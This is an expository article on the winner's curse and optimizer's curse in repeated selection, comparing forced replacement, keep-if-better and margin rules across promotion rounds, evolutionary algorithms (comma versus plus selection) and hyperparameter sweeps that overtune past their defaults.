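# Forced-winner bias: selection pipelines that must promote a candidate every round

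## Promotion rounds, the winner's curse and the option to keep the incumbent

Many systems improve by repeated selection. A team trains several versions of a model, scores each on a test and uses the top scorer. A website shows visitors three designs of a page and adopts the one that sold the most. A program rewrites its own instructions in four ways and continues with the rewrite that did best. All these scores are noisy because they come from a finite number of test items, games or visitors. "Forced-winner bias" is a descriptive label, not an established term, for what goes wrong when such a pipeline must name a winner every time, even when no candidate is better than the version already in use. Research in statistics, machine learning and online experimentation covers the problem, mostly under two older names, the winner's curse and the optimizer's curse.

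### Four ways to end a round

A promotion round is one cycle of scoring and deciding. It begins with an incumbent, or status quo, which is the version in place. A source of changes, such as an engineer, a training run or a random mutation, produces candidates to compete with it. The pipeline scores them on a selection set, the data used for the promotion decision, and then applies a rule to choose which version enters the next round.

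Under forced replacement, the best-scoring candidate always replaces the incumbent. Keep-if-better, also known as greedy acceptance, promotes that candidate only if its measured score exceeds the incumbent's. A margin rule also requires the measured gain to pass a threshold or a statistical test. Abstention means that a round has no winner, so the incumbent stays or the team gathers more data. Keep-if-better and margin rules abstain implicitly when no candidate qualifies, but a pipeline can also treat "no winner" as an explicit result and act on it.

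*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) makes a related distinction between two kinds of experiment. In a "champion-challenger" test, an existing version is the default, and the experimenter wants to know whether switching is worthwhile. In a "pick-the-best" test, there is no default, and the experimenter must choose a winner. Forced replacement treats a champion-challenger test as a pick-the-best test.

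Selecting a fixed number of winners has an advantage. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, simulated 100 candidates competing for 10 places while the average quality of the pool drifted unnoticed. Taking the top ten captured 96% of the quality that a perfect judge would have found, however far the pool drifted. A bar set in advance captured between 64% and 85%, mostly because places went unfilled. An empty place is a loss in that simulation, but it usually isn't in a promotion round, because the incumbent fills it. Arbuzov also cautions that a fixed count becomes a disadvantage when a weak pool should yield fewer winners.

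### A model of one round

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, present a simple statistical model of language models that edit their own instructions. The mathematics is older and applies to any candidate with a score. Each of K candidates has a true effect, which is the change in real performance if it replaced the incumbent. True effects are normally distributed with mean μ and variance s². The mean μ, called the proposal bias, is negative when most changes do harm. The measured effect equals the true effect plus an independent error with mean zero and variance e². The candidate with the highest measured effect wins.

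The size of e depends on the test. In Hu and Tang's runs, the per-item variance of the difference between a candidate and its incumbent ranged from about 0.03 to 0.2. On a 100-item test, that puts e between about 1.7 and 4.5 percentage points, which is larger than many of the improvements people hope to detect.

Two facts give all the formulas. One is that the highest of K normal draws lies on average κ standard deviations above the mean, where κ stands for the expected maximum of K standard normal variables. It is 0.56 for two candidates, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten and 1.77 for sixteen. Measured effects have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²), so the winner's expected measured change is

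μ + κ·√(s² + e²).

The other is regression to the mean. An extreme score usually owes part of its height to luck, and the luck does not carry over to the next measurement. In this model a candidate that scored x has an expected true effect of μ + h²(x − μ), where h² = s²/(s² + e²) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between candidates. Only that share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is genuine. Multiplying the lead, κ·√(s² + e²), by h² gives the expected true change under forced replacement:

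μ + κ·s²/√(s² + e²).

The measured gain exceeds the true gain by κ·e²/√(s² + e²), the difference between the two expressions. Arbuzov derives the same quantity from a model of hiring panels and leaderboards. This overstatement doesn't depend on μ. The winner's score is too high by the same amount whether the candidates are mostly good or mostly terrible, so people can't use its size to tell which is the case.

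### The two curses

The term "winner's curse" comes from auctions. When several companies bid for an oil lease that is worth the same to all of them, the company that most overestimates the oil tends to bid highest. Statisticians now use the term for any estimate selected partly by luck. In *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, Zrnic and Fithian (2024) apply it to treatments, models and hyperparameters (settings the designer fixes before a training run). They note that the bias is worst when there are many close competitors.

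*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its other name. The paper is about decision analysis, where consultants estimate the value of each option and recommend the one with the highest estimate. A decision maker who follows that advice should expect disappointment on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. The paper built on the work of J. Richard Harrison and James March, who in 1984 had studied "postdecision surprise", the difference between a chosen option's actual value and its estimated value.

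*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a general two-step proof that, when estimates are unbiased, the option with the highest estimate is not underestimated on average. The proof starts with the overestimate, which is the chosen option's estimate minus its true value. The first step replaces that true value with the true value of the best option, which is at least as high, so the difference falls or stays the same. The second step replaces the chosen option's estimate with the best option's estimate, which is no higher, so the difference again falls or stays the same. The result is the error in the best option's estimate, which averages zero because the estimate is unbiased. The original overestimate is at least as large, so its average cannot be negative. The proof does not require normal distributions or independent errors.

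Smith and Winkler's illustrations use options of fixed value. With three equally good options and independent errors, the winner's estimate is too high by 85% of one standard deviation on average. Spreading the true values apart reduces this overestimate slowly, as the best option wins on merit more often. A simulation error in the original paper made the reduction look faster. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) revised the overestimate from 0.22 to 0.54 standard deviations. The best option wins 73% of the time in that case. Positive correlation between the errors also reduces the overestimate, because picking the top estimate adds less bias when the estimates tend to be too high or too low together.

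### A worked example

Suppose a round has four candidates whose true effects have a standard deviation of one point (s = 1), measured with noise of three points (e = 3). The average candidate lowers the score by two points (μ = −2), and for simplicity the incumbent's score is known exactly. The measured effects then have a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.16 points.

With forced replacement, the measured score then rises by about 1.3 points a round (−2 + 1.03 × 3.16), while true performance falls by about 1.7 points a round (−2 + 1.03/3.16).

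The keep-if-better rule helps less than one might expect. At least one of the four candidates still scores above the incumbent in about 71% of rounds, because a three-point error easily hides a two-point loss. Promotions appear to gain 2.3 points on average but actually lose 1.6, which works out to a true loss of 1.1 points per round.

What would a better rule do? The expected true effect of the winner is μ + h²(x − μ), and promoting it makes sense only when that is positive. Solving for x gives a bar on the measured gain of

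−μ·e²/s².

Hu and Tang derive this threshold as the best rule for a single round with independent noise, and note that greedy acceptance, which sets the threshold at zero, is optimal only when μ = 0. In the example the threshold is 2 × 9/1 = 18 points. A score that high would occur in roughly one round in two billion, so the best rule is effectively to keep the incumbent. About 9% of rounds contain a candidate that truly beats the incumbent, but it can't be identified from the measurement, and even a perfect measurement would yield only 0.03 points a round.

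If the average candidate instead improves on the incumbent by half a point (μ = +0.5) and everything else stays the same, forced replacement gains about 0.83 points a round and keep-if-better about 0.81, so forcing a winner is very slightly better. Keep-if-better keeps the incumbent in about 4% of rounds, when all four candidates score below it, but the candidates rejected in those rounds are actually 0.4 points better on average. The best bar is −4.5, which means promoting a candidate even when it scores four points below the incumbent.

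The table also includes a conventional margin rule, a one-sided test at the 5% level, which here requires a measured gain of 1.645 × 3, or 4.9 points.

| Proposal bias | Rule | Rounds with a promotion | Measured change per round | True change per round | Overstatement per promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Forced replacement | 100% | +1.3 | −1.7 | 2.9 |
| −2 | Keep-if-better | 71% | +1.6 | −1.1 | 3.9 |
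| −2 | Margin rule, 5% test | 6% | +0.3 | −0.07 | 7.3 |
| −2 | Margin rule, best bar (18) | almost none | 0 | 0 | – |
| +0.5 | Forced replacement | 100% | +3.8 | +0.83 | 2.9 |
| +0.5 | Keep-if-better | 96% | +3.8 | +0.81 | 3.1 |
| +0.5 | Margin rule, 5% test | 28% | +1.8 | +0.31 | 5.4 |
| +0.5 | Margin rule, best bar (−4.5) | over 99.99% | +3.8 | +0.83 | 2.9 |

The 5% test removes nearly all the damage when proposals are bad, but loses more than half of the available gain when they are good. Its bar depends only on e. The best bar is harder to use in practice because it also depends on μ and s, which a team has to estimate from past rounds or a pilot study. Its formula also maximizes only the current round's gain and leaves out the effect of a promotion on later rounds.

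For these values of s, e and K, forced replacement beats never changing anything as long as μ is above −0.33. So the case for forcing a winner depends mostly on how good the proposals are. They can be poor in practice. In Hu and Tang's experiments, most rewrites after the first made the system worse.

When μ is negative, generating more candidates helps forced replacement only slightly and makes keep-if-better worse. With sixteen candidates instead of four, the measured gain under forced replacement rises from 1.3 to 3.6 points a round, but the true loss falls only from 1.7 to 1.4. Under keep-if-better, the true loss grows from 1.1 to 1.4, because some candidate beats the incumbent by luck in 99% of rounds, so the rule almost never keeps it. A team that tests many candidates briefly can therefore end up with something close to forced replacement without intending to.

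Suppose instead that the team scores each candidate on sixteen times as much data, which cuts e from 3 points to 0.75. Keep-if-better then loses only 0.07 points a round, while forced replacement still loses 1.2. Even more data could reduce the forced-replacement loss only to 1.0, the loss with no measurement error, because the best of four mostly harmful changes is usually still harmful. Reducing it further would take a different rule or better proposals.

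Some of these figures assume that the incumbent's quality is known exactly. Usually the incumbent's score is noisy too, and its error is the same for every candidate in the round. This shared error does not change the candidates' ranking, so the true change under forced replacement stays the same. However, it makes comparisons with the incumbent less reliable, which affects keep-if-better and margin rules. The best rule then has to consider the whole batch's scores as well as the winner's. The normal distribution is also a simplification, since Hu and Tang found occasional catastrophic rewrites, which give the true effects a long tail on the harmful side.

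### An inflated score, a worse version and a drift

People often use "winner's curse" for three different problems: a score that is too high, a current version that is worse than one the pipeline could have had, and performance that declines over many rounds. These problems frequently occur together, but each can happen without the others, and they need different fixes.

The curse that Smith and Winkler described affects the score. Gelman (2026) states in *The optimizer's curse* that the optimizer's decisions need not be bad, even though the naive estimate of how well they will turn out is wrong. When every candidate is equally good, picking the top scorer is as sensible as any other choice, yet the disappointment is largest.

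*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulates the assignment of refugees to cities in a setting where no assignment can improve on a random one. A standard method, which uses predictive models both to optimize the assignment and to evaluate the result, showed employment gains of around 60%. The whole gain was fictitious, although the choice left nobody in the simulation worse off. Part of the inflation came from systematic error in the predictive models, which is a wider problem than the random noise considered so far.

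The worked example also shows the reverse case if we remove the measurement error and keep forced replacement. The measured change and the true change are then both −1.0, but the pipeline still promotes the candidate, so a worse version goes into use. Correcting the score would not help, because it is already accurate.

Berman and colleagues connect the two quantities with an identity. Call the winner's score minus its own true value the selective curse, and the winner's score minus the true value of the best available option the global curse. The selective curse minus the global curse equals regret, the amount lost by not using the best option. In the worked example with μ = −2, counting the incumbent among the available options, the selective curse under forced replacement is 2.9 points, the global curse is 1.2 and the regret is 1.7. Since regret depends only on which option the team chose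 and not on what it believed about that option, a method that produces a more honest estimate may do nothing for the choice. (Methods for correcting the reported effects of experiments come up under online A/B tests.)

Drift also requires that each round's candidates derive from the current incumbent. If each candidate is an edit of the incumbent, and the average edit makes it two points worse regardless of how good it was, forced replacement loses 1.7 points every round. Ten rounds lose 17 points, while the measured gains add up to +13. If the candidates instead come from a fixed source that doesn't depend on the incumbent, such as fresh random settings in a search, the loss happens only once, because the version in use is always the best-looking of the latest batch. Intermediate cases are probably common. As an incumbent deteriorates, it becomes easier to improve on, so μ rises, and the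 decline should level off once μ reaches about −0.33.

Keep-if-better can also drift downward. Hu and Tang prove this for the case where all candidates are equally harmful (s = 0) and each round uses a fresh selection set. Performance then falls each round by an average of |μ| times the probability of a promotion, even though every promotion shows a gain on the selection set. With the example's other numbers unchanged, the rule promotes a candidate in 69% of rounds and performance falls by about 1.4 points a round.

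Rescoring the current and original versions on held-out data, which played no part in any selection, would reveal the slide, but a log of each winner's gain over its immediate predecessor would not. When a system reuses one selection set for many rounds, as most do, an incumbent that won partly by luck on those items keeps its lucky score, and later candidates have to beat it. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. It could protect a pipeline against harmful changes, but it could also block real improvements.

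### Abstention and the inflated score

Pipelines that can keep the incumbent overstate the gains of the candidates they do promote by more than pipelines that must replace it, as the last column of the table shows. With μ = −2, the overstatement per promotion is 2.9 points under forced replacement, 3.9 under keep-if-better and 7.3 under the 5% test. Under the 5% test, a promoted candidate shows an average gain of 6.1 points but actually does 1.2 points of harm.

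The mechanism is easier to see with a single candidate, because there is no best-of-several selection. Hu and Tang consider a candidate whose true effect is −e, where e is one standard deviation of the noise. Its score is unbiased, but keep-if-better accepts it only when the error exceeds +e. This happens 16% of the time, and the average error in those cases is about 1.53e. An accepted candidate therefore appears to gain about half a standard deviation when it has actually lost a whole one. The rule works as intended, rejecting the harmful change five times out of six, but the scores of accepted changes are worse evidence than the scores of all tested changes.

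van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, prove a general version for published research, where journals prefer statistically significant results. Among estimates that pass a threshold, the magnitude of the effect is too large on average. The excess grows as the threshold rises or the noise increases, and it falls as the true effect gets larger. They warn that a stricter significance level, a popular proposal for making science more reliable, can make the exaggeration worse. The same trade-off faces anyone who sets a margin rule. A high bar means fewer bad promotions and a more misleading number attached to each promotion that remains.

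The average quality of what a rule promotes can also be a misleading measure of the rule. Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, compare selecting a fixed share of a population with selecting everyone who clears a fixed bar. When the share is fixed, less noise always means better selections. When the bar is fixed, extra noise can raise the average true value of the selected group even as the total loss from selection mistakes grows. Noise can exclude members who were only just worth selecting, which raises the average of those who remain but loses the value the excluded members would have added. With independent normal errors, this happens only when the bar is so lenient that nearly 80% or more of the population would clear it without noise. A comparison of promotion rules should therefore count the true change in value over all rounds, with a zero for each round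 in which the incumbent stayed.

Shrinkage corrects the inflated score, whether or not the pipeline can abstain. It moves each measured effect toward the average by multiplying its distance from the average by h². Smith and Winkler recommended a Bayesian version of this, and van Zwet and Cator show that in their model the bias of the shrunken estimate disappears as the threshold rises, while the bias of the raw estimate keeps growing. In the worked example, a candidate that measures six points better than the incumbent has an expected true effect of −2 + 0.1 × 8, or −1.2. The shrunken estimate also shows whether the candidate deserves promotion, but only if the estimates of μ, s and e are about right. Someone who assumed μ = 0 would shrink the same six points to +0.6 and promote the candidate.

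## Evolutionary algorithms that always discard the parent

Two standard evolutionary algorithms differ only in whether the incumbent may stay, and mathematicians have proved how long each takes on simple problems. An evolutionary algorithm makes random changes to an existing solution and selects among the results. The existing solution, called the parent, is the incumbent, and the changed copies, called offspring, are the candidates. The score is called fitness, and each round is a generation.

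The (1,λ) algorithm creates λ offspring from one parent and makes the best of them the next parent, even if all of them are worse than the old one. This rule, called comma selection, is the purest form of forced replacement. The (1+λ) algorithm uses plus selection, in which the parent competes too. *Larger Offspring Populations Help the (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm to Overcome the Noise* (2023) describes the best offspring replacing the parent only if its fitness is not worse, which is keep-if-better with ties going to the offspring.

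### One generation on OneMax

OneMax is the simplest test problem for evolutionary algorithms. A solution is a string of n bits, and its fitness is the number of ones, measured without error. Each offspring is a copy of the parent in which every bit flips with probability 1/n, so on average one bit changes.

When a 100-bit parent has 95 ones, a random flip is far more likely to hit a one than a zero, so offspring score 0.9 points lower than the parent on average. About 2% of offspring are better, 38% are equally good and 60% are worse. Nearly all the equally good ones are exact copies, because 37% of offspring have no flipped bits.

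If a parent scoring 95 has three offspring that score 94, 93 and 94, plus selection keeps the parent, while comma selection discards it and drops to 94. From a parent at 95, all three offspring are worse in 21% of generations and at least one is better in fewer than 6%, so comma selection tends to move to lower scores. At lower scores there are more zeros to correct, so improvements are more likely. Gains and losses balance at about 87 ones, and the search stays near that level, reaching 100 only through a long run of luck.

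The last step is the hardest. The table shows the possible outcomes of one generation when the parent has 99 ones out of 100. Both rules have the same chance of finding the optimum, but only comma selection can replace the parent with a worse offspring.

| Offspring per generation | Chance of reaching the optimum | Chance of falling back under comma selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 63% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 25% |
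| 5 | 1.8% | 10% |
| 10 | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| 15 | 5.4% | 0.09% |

The chance of success grows roughly in proportion to the number of offspring, while the chance of a setback shrinks exponentially.

### How many offspring make up for the lost parent

Rowe and Sudholt (2014), in *The choice of the offspring population size in the (1,λ) evolutionary algorithm*, found that comma selection becomes efficient on OneMax once the number of offspring reaches the logarithm of n to base e/(e − 1), or about 2.18 ln n, where n is the number of bits. That comes to about 10 offspring for 100 bits, 15 for 1,000 and 30 for a million.

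Antipov, Doerr and Yang (2019) state the result exactly in *The Efficiency Threshold for the Offspring Population Size of the (μ,λ) EA*. With λ at or above the threshold, the algorithm needs O(n log n + λn) fitness evaluations on average. If λ is at most (1 − ε) times the threshold for a fixed ε > 0, it needs exp(Ω(n^(ε/2))) evaluations with high probability, which grows faster than any power of n. The theorem doesn't cover a narrow range of λ just below the threshold, and because it applies to large n, it doesn't rule out a lucky run on a short string.

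The base of the logarithm comes from the probability that an offspring is an exact copy of its parent, which is about 1/e for large n. All λ offspring therefore differ from the parent with probability about (1 − 1/e)^λ, which equals 1/n at the threshold. Near the optimum, nearly every offspring that differs is worse, so this is roughly the chance of a setback in each generation. At the threshold, the chance of finding the last missing 1-bit is almost four times the chance of a setback for 100 bits, and more than five times for 1,000. Setbacks become more likely than successes only somewhat below the threshold, with seven or fewer offspring for 100 bits.

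So when scores are exact, enough candidates per round can substitute for keeping the parent, because an identical string among the offspring takes its place. In the previous section's worked example, forced replacement lost a full point a round even without measurement error because every candidate differed from the incumbent and most were harmful. On OneMax, more than a third of the candidates are identical to the parent.

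Comma selection needs many more offspring when mutation cannot produce copies of the parent. Suppose mutation always flips exactly one bit. A parent with 99 ones out of 100 then produces, on average, one string with 100 ones for every 99 strings with 98. Comma selection needs 69 offspring to make a step forward as likely as a step back, compared with about eight under the usual mutation. A pipeline whose candidates always differ from the incumbent, as a model does after further training, is closer to the one-bit case. It can keep the incumbent only if someone deliberately enters it as a candidate, which amounts to plus selection.

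Algorithms with several parents need copies too. Antipov and colleagues explain that if μ parents produce λ offspring and the best μ offspring survive, the number of top-scoring individuals changes by a factor of about λ/(eμ) per generation. Good solutions therefore die out when there are clearly fewer than e (about 2.7) offspring per parent. When there are clearly more, and λ is at least a large enough multiple of log n, the running time is polynomial.

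### Discarding the parent to leave a local optimum

The usual argument for comma selection is that keeping the best solution can trap a search at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves even though better ones exist further away. A search using plus selection stays there until a single mutation produces something at least as good. Comma selection can move to a worse solution and continue from there.

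The classic example is Cliff, a fitness function that rises with the number of ones, drops suddenly near the optimum and then rises again. With a well-chosen λ, comma selection solves it in about n⁴ evaluations, while plus selection needs exponential time for any λ. Jorritsma, Lengler and Sudholt (2025) report these results in *Comma Selection Outperforms Plus Selection on OneMax with Randomly Planted Optima* but consider Cliff unrepresentative. Most neighbours of a point just past the drop lie back on top of the cliff, whereas a random walk near an ordinary optimum tends to lead away from that optimum.

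Jorritsma and colleagues built a different test by starting with OneMax and giving each string, with a small probability p, a fixed bonus d. Those strings become isolated peaks on an otherwise smooth slope. Once plus selection lands on a peak, it usually has to find another string with a bonus before it can move, and only a fraction p of strings have one. For suitable settings, comma selection gets within a set distance of the all-ones string in on the order of n ln n evaluations, while plus selection takes longer by a factor of order 1/p. They also prove that, under broad conditions, plus selection is slower by at most a factor of order n ln n.

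Bonuses of varying size slow plus selection much more. Lengler, Schiller and Sieberling (2024), in *Plus Strategies are Exponentially Slower for Planted Optima of Random Height*, drew each bonus at random, for example from an exponential or normal distribution. Plus selection then usually finds a slightly higher peak before it escapes the current one. The higher peak is harder to leave and typically lies further from the all-ones string. The search keeps moving to such peaks and needs more than polynomial time to get near its target, while comma selection still needs only about n log n evaluations.

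In both tests, a string gets the same score every time the algorithm evaluates it, much like a candidate in a pipeline that reuses one selection set. If the bonuses are lucky errors on that set rather than real merit, plus selection moves from one overrated incumbent to an even more overrated one. The analogy is loose because neighbouring strings have independent bonuses in these tests, whereas similar versions of a model tend to make similar mistakes.

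The escape works only if no offspring is a copy of the parent. On a long string, this happens about once in 40 generations with 8 offspring, once in 970 with 15, and once in a million with 30. Comma selection therefore behaves differently from plus selection only below Rowe and Sudholt's threshold, where it can't reliably find the exact optimum of OneMax. Jorritsma and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring only a solution that is good enough. By their formula, getting within 50 bits of the optimum of a 1,000-bit string takes about 7 offspring per generation, few enough for escapes to happen regularly.

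However, on Jump, a function where the search must cross a gap of poor solutions to reach the optimum, comma selection (which discards the parents) is no better than plus selection (which can keep them) for any number of parents and offspring. *Does Comma Selection Help To Cope With Local Optima* (2020) proves that a population made up entirely of local optima almost always stays that way in the next generation, unless it finds the global optimum. Specialists at a 2022 seminar in Dagstuhl, Germany, concluded that practitioners liked comma strategies for escaping local optima but that theory had few convincing examples of this working.

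These running times are measured until the algorithm first evaluates a good enough solution, so temporary losses only make the search longer. A search program can save the best solution it has found and continue from a worse one, but a website that serves its current version to customers exposes them to every bad generation. Comma selection's advantage therefore carries over best to pipelines that can explore from one version while they deploy another.

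### The parent with a lucky score

When each measurement carries fresh random error, plus selection can keep a mediocre parent for many generations because of one stored lucky score, much like the lock-in that Hu and Tang describe. Comma selection discards that score along with the parent after one generation.

The obvious remedy under plus selection is to re-evaluate the parent each time it is compared with an offspring. *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) notes that this could smooth out the noise but requires more computation. With one offspring per generation, re-evaluation doubles the number of measurements.

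A comma algorithm with enough offspring has much the same effect without a separate step. On average, five or six of 15 offspring are copies of the parent, and each copy gets a new measurement. *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (2024) finds that comma and plus selection tolerate noise equally well on OneMax once λ is on the order of log n, because the offspring nearly always include a copy of the parent.

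However, re-evaluation can make the search worse. In *Local Performance of the (1 + 1)-ES in a Noisy Environment* (2002), Arnold and Beyer studied an evolution strategy, an evolutionary algorithm that works on real numbers instead of bits. One parent produces one offspring by adding a normally distributed step to each coordinate, and the aim is to get as close as possible to a target point in a space with very many dimensions. Without re-evaluation, the parent's stored score soon becomes too good on average, a bias they call overvaluation, and the search can stagnate for long periods. Yet the expected progress per generation was never negative, and with well-chosen step sizes it was at least as high as with re-evaluation. With re-evaluation, strong noise made the search move away from the target on average for a wide range of step sizes.

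This happens because an overvalued parent acts as an accidental margin rule. Most small measured gains come from noise, and the inflated score blocks them. Some overvaluation is therefore useful, and Arnold and Beyer calculate that the best average amount, in their scaled units, is e², the variance of one measurement. In those units, an offspring's true effect has mean μ = −σ²/2 and variance s² = σ², where σ is the step size. The formula for the best bar in a single promotion round, −μ·e²/s², gives the same answer once 2e² replaces e² to account for noise in both the parent's and the offspring's scores: (σ²/2)·2e²/σ² = e².

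The overvaluation that builds up by itself is larger than this, so the search also rejects too many real improvements. Arnold and Beyer suggest that occasional re-evaluation may be better than either extreme.

Stale scores can also mislead the algorithm's control of step size. Many evolution strategies use the one-fifth rule, which lengthens steps when more than a fifth of offspring beat the parent and shortens them when fewer do. With an overvalued parent and moderate noise, no step size gives a success rate of one fifth, so the rule keeps shortening the steps, which eventually lowers the success rate further. In one 40-dimensional run of 2,000 generations, Arnold and Beyer saw only two real improvements after generation 500. A team could make the same mistake by taking a low promotion rate as a sign that its changes are too bold.

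Antipov and Doerr (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, found a starker contrast on LeadingOnes, a problem where fitness is the number of ones before the first zero. Noise flips one random bit before some measurements. An algorithm with one parent and one offspring that uses re-evaluation runs in polynomial time only if noise affects at most a share of order (log n)/n² of measurements, but without re-evaluation it can tolerate noise in a constant share. Their bound on the expected number of generations without re-evaluation is about n²(1 + q)/(1 − q)², where q is the share of measurements affected, so noise in 10% of measurements raises the bound by only 36%.

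The difference is so large because re-evaluation can make a good parent look much worse than it is. If the parent has 90 leading ones and noise flips its tenth bit during re-evaluation, it scores 9, and an offspring with only 20 leading ones can replace it. A stored score can't drop like this. It can still be too high, but only if noise flipped the parent's first zero when it was first measured, which has probability at most q/n. A later mutation can flip that same bit and make the inflated score correct.

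Whether re-evaluation helps depends on how noise affects scores. One flipped bit can lower a LeadingOnes score drastically, but it rarely raises one. Antipov and Doerr also cite an algorithm modelled on ant colonies that handles shortest-path problems with random travel costs well when it re-evaluates its solutions, but can hardly solve them otherwise. Re-evaluation seems most useful where scores can be far too high, and most harmful where they can be far too low.

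### Noise close to the optimum

Comma selection removes stale scores, but each generation's choice is still noisy. Beyer (2000), in *Evolutionary algorithms in noisy environments*, identifies two main effects of noise on a simple quadratic problem. Progress slows, and the search stops some distance from the optimum. Beyer calls this distance the residual location error.

Kruisselbrink (2012), in *Evolution strategies for robust optimization*, reproduced this with two strategies that replace all their parents every generation. Each ran 100 times on a ten-dimensional problem at several constant noise levels. Early progress was the same at every level. Each search then stalled while still replacing its parents, and stronger noise made it stall sooner and further from the optimum. Far from the optimum, candidates differ by much more than the measurement error. As the search gets closer, the differences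 (s in the selection model) shrink while the error (e) stays the same, so h² approaches zero and selection becomes close to a random draw.

Hammel and Bäck (1994), in *Evolution strategies on noisy functions*, compared two remedies: measuring each candidate several times and using larger populations. Keeping more parents from the same number of offspring requires no extra measurements, but it weakens selection and slows the search. With more offspring, Kruisselbrink's strategies got closer to the optimum but also progressed more slowly. Repeated measurement is inefficient at this stage. In Beyer's analysis, the remaining distance to the optimum grows with the square root of the noise, and averaging m measurements divides the noise by √m, so halving the distance takes sixteen measurements per candidate.

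## Hyperparameter sweeps that end up worse than the default

Machine-learning software usually comes with default hyperparameters, and teams run sweeps to find better ones. The default is the incumbent, and every other configuration (a different learning rate, say, or deeper decision trees) is a candidate. The team can take configurations from a fixed grid, draw them at random or use Bayesian optimization, which predicts from the results so far which settings to test next. It then trains a model with each configuration and measures the error on validation data kept out of training. The simplest method, holdout, reserves one part of the data, often 20%, for validation. Five-fold cross-validation divides the data into five parts, trains five models that each leave out a different part, and averages their errors on the parts they left out. The team keeps the configuration with the lowest validation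 error and usually retrains it on all the data.

A sweep that leaves out the default has to replace it. Including the default makes the sweep follow the keep-if-better rule, which still rarely keeps the default when there are many noisy candidates. There can also be more candidates than people count. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters*, point out that people often experiment informally with data preparation, such as how to fill in missing values, without realizing that this is tuning, and then fail to account for it when they evaluate the final model.

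Andrew Ng warned in 1997 that the model with the lowest validation error may not have the lowest true error. In 2010, Gavin Cawley and Nicola Talbot showed on synthetic data that validation error can keep falling while error on held-out test data rises.

### Overtuning and meta-overfitting

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, gave this effect a formal definition and a name, overtuning. At any point in a sweep, call the configuration with the lowest validation error so far the leader. The first leader is the default or, if the sweep leaves that out, the first configuration tried. Then

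overtuning = the current leader's test error − the lowest test error of any leader so far,

relative overtuning = overtuning ÷ (the first leader's test error − the lowest test error of any leader so far),

meta-overfitting = the current leader's test error − its validation error.

Suppose the default has a test error of 20%, a later leader has 15% and the final leader has 17%. Overtuning is 2 percentage points and relative overtuning is 0.4, so the sweep lost 40% of the improvement it had found. If the final leader's test error were 21%, relative overtuning would be 1.2. Any value above 1 means the team would have done better to keep the default.

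Meta-overfitting concerns only the score, so the choice can still be right, as with the optimizer's curse. Schneider and colleagues give an example with two configurations. The first has a validation error of 30% and a test error of 40%, and the second has 20% and 35%. The second has the larger gap between validation and test error, but it is still the better configuration. Overtuning does require such a gap in at least one of the leading configurations, because otherwise the configuration with the lowest validation error would also have the lowest test error.

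A sweep with some overtuning can also be better than one without any. A team that tries a single configuration cannot overtune, but it may get an error of 35%, while a team that tries ten might overtune by two percentage points and still reach 22%.

### How often sweeps overtune

Schneider and colleagues reanalyzed seven public collections of sweeps, most of them on tabular data. About 60% of runs had no overtuning, and 70% had relative overtuning below 0.1. In about 10% of runs it was above 1, meaning the chosen configuration was worse than the default or the first one tried.

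These figures leave out about 38.5% of all runs, in which no leader improved the test result by at least 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Relative overtuning divides by that improvement, so it becomes unstable or undefined when the improvement is close to zero. The 10% that ended below their starting point are therefore about 6% of all runs, and the number of excluded runs that did the same is unknown. For two collections, WDTB and TabZilla, Schneider and colleagues also removed the defaults and started from a random configuration, which is probably easier to beat than settings a developer chose with care.

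Overtuning varied widely across the collections. FCNet, which covers small neural networks on four regression problems, showed almost none, and LCBench and PD1 showed very little. In TabRepo and the data from *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* (Nagler, Schneider and colleagues, 2024), more than half of the runs overtuned and more than 15% ended up worse than they started. Some of this may be noise in the test data. The lowest test error among several leaders is partly luck, so overtuning can appear even when all the leaders are equally good.

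In *TabBioMed*, Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues (2026) directly compared tuned models with real defaults. They tuned 21 types of model on up to 94 biomedical datasets, trying up to 100 configurations each, and kept the default eligible for selection. On held-out test data, the tuned version did better in 69% of 1,889 comparisons, the default did better in 24%, and the two tied exactly in 7%. An exact tie is the expected result when a sweep selects the default, so the low share of ties suggests that the default was rarely selected.

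| Test measure | Comparisons | Default did better | Median loss from tuning in those cases | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC (yes/no predictions) | 993 | 31% | 1.1 points | 24.4 points |
| Log loss (three or more classes) | 601 | 17% | 0.016 | 0.49 |
| Mean squared error (numbers) | 295 | 14% | 9% more error | 64% more error |

ROC AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and log loss penalizes confident wrong predictions.

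The 31% is a raw count, and it does not mean that tuning did real harm in 31% of cases. If tuning made no difference, the default would still win about half of the comparisons that were not ties. The differences between models are more informative. For support vector machines, an older family of classifiers, the default did better on only 5% of datasets. For TabPFNv2.5, a model pretrained to work on new tables with little adjustment, the default did better on 46% and the tuned version on 43%. The real differences between TabPFNv2.5's configurations are probably small compared with the noise, so the sweep chose among them largely by luck.

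### Data, metrics and search methods

Schneider and colleagues analyzed 14,400 of Nagler and colleagues' random searches to find out what makes overtuning more likely. Each search tried 500 configurations on a yes/no prediction problem. The odds of overtuning were 47% lower with 5,000 rows of data than with 500. They rose as a search tried more configurations but levelled off after roughly 380. They were also about five times as high for CatBoost, a flexible method that combines many decision trees, as for a simple linear model.

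Overtuning was more common with ROC AUC or log loss than with accuracy, but when it occurred, relative overtuning was smaller, and with log loss it was less than half as large. This may be because accuracy on 100 validation rows moves in steps of one percentage point, so the leading configuration changes less often but by a larger margin.

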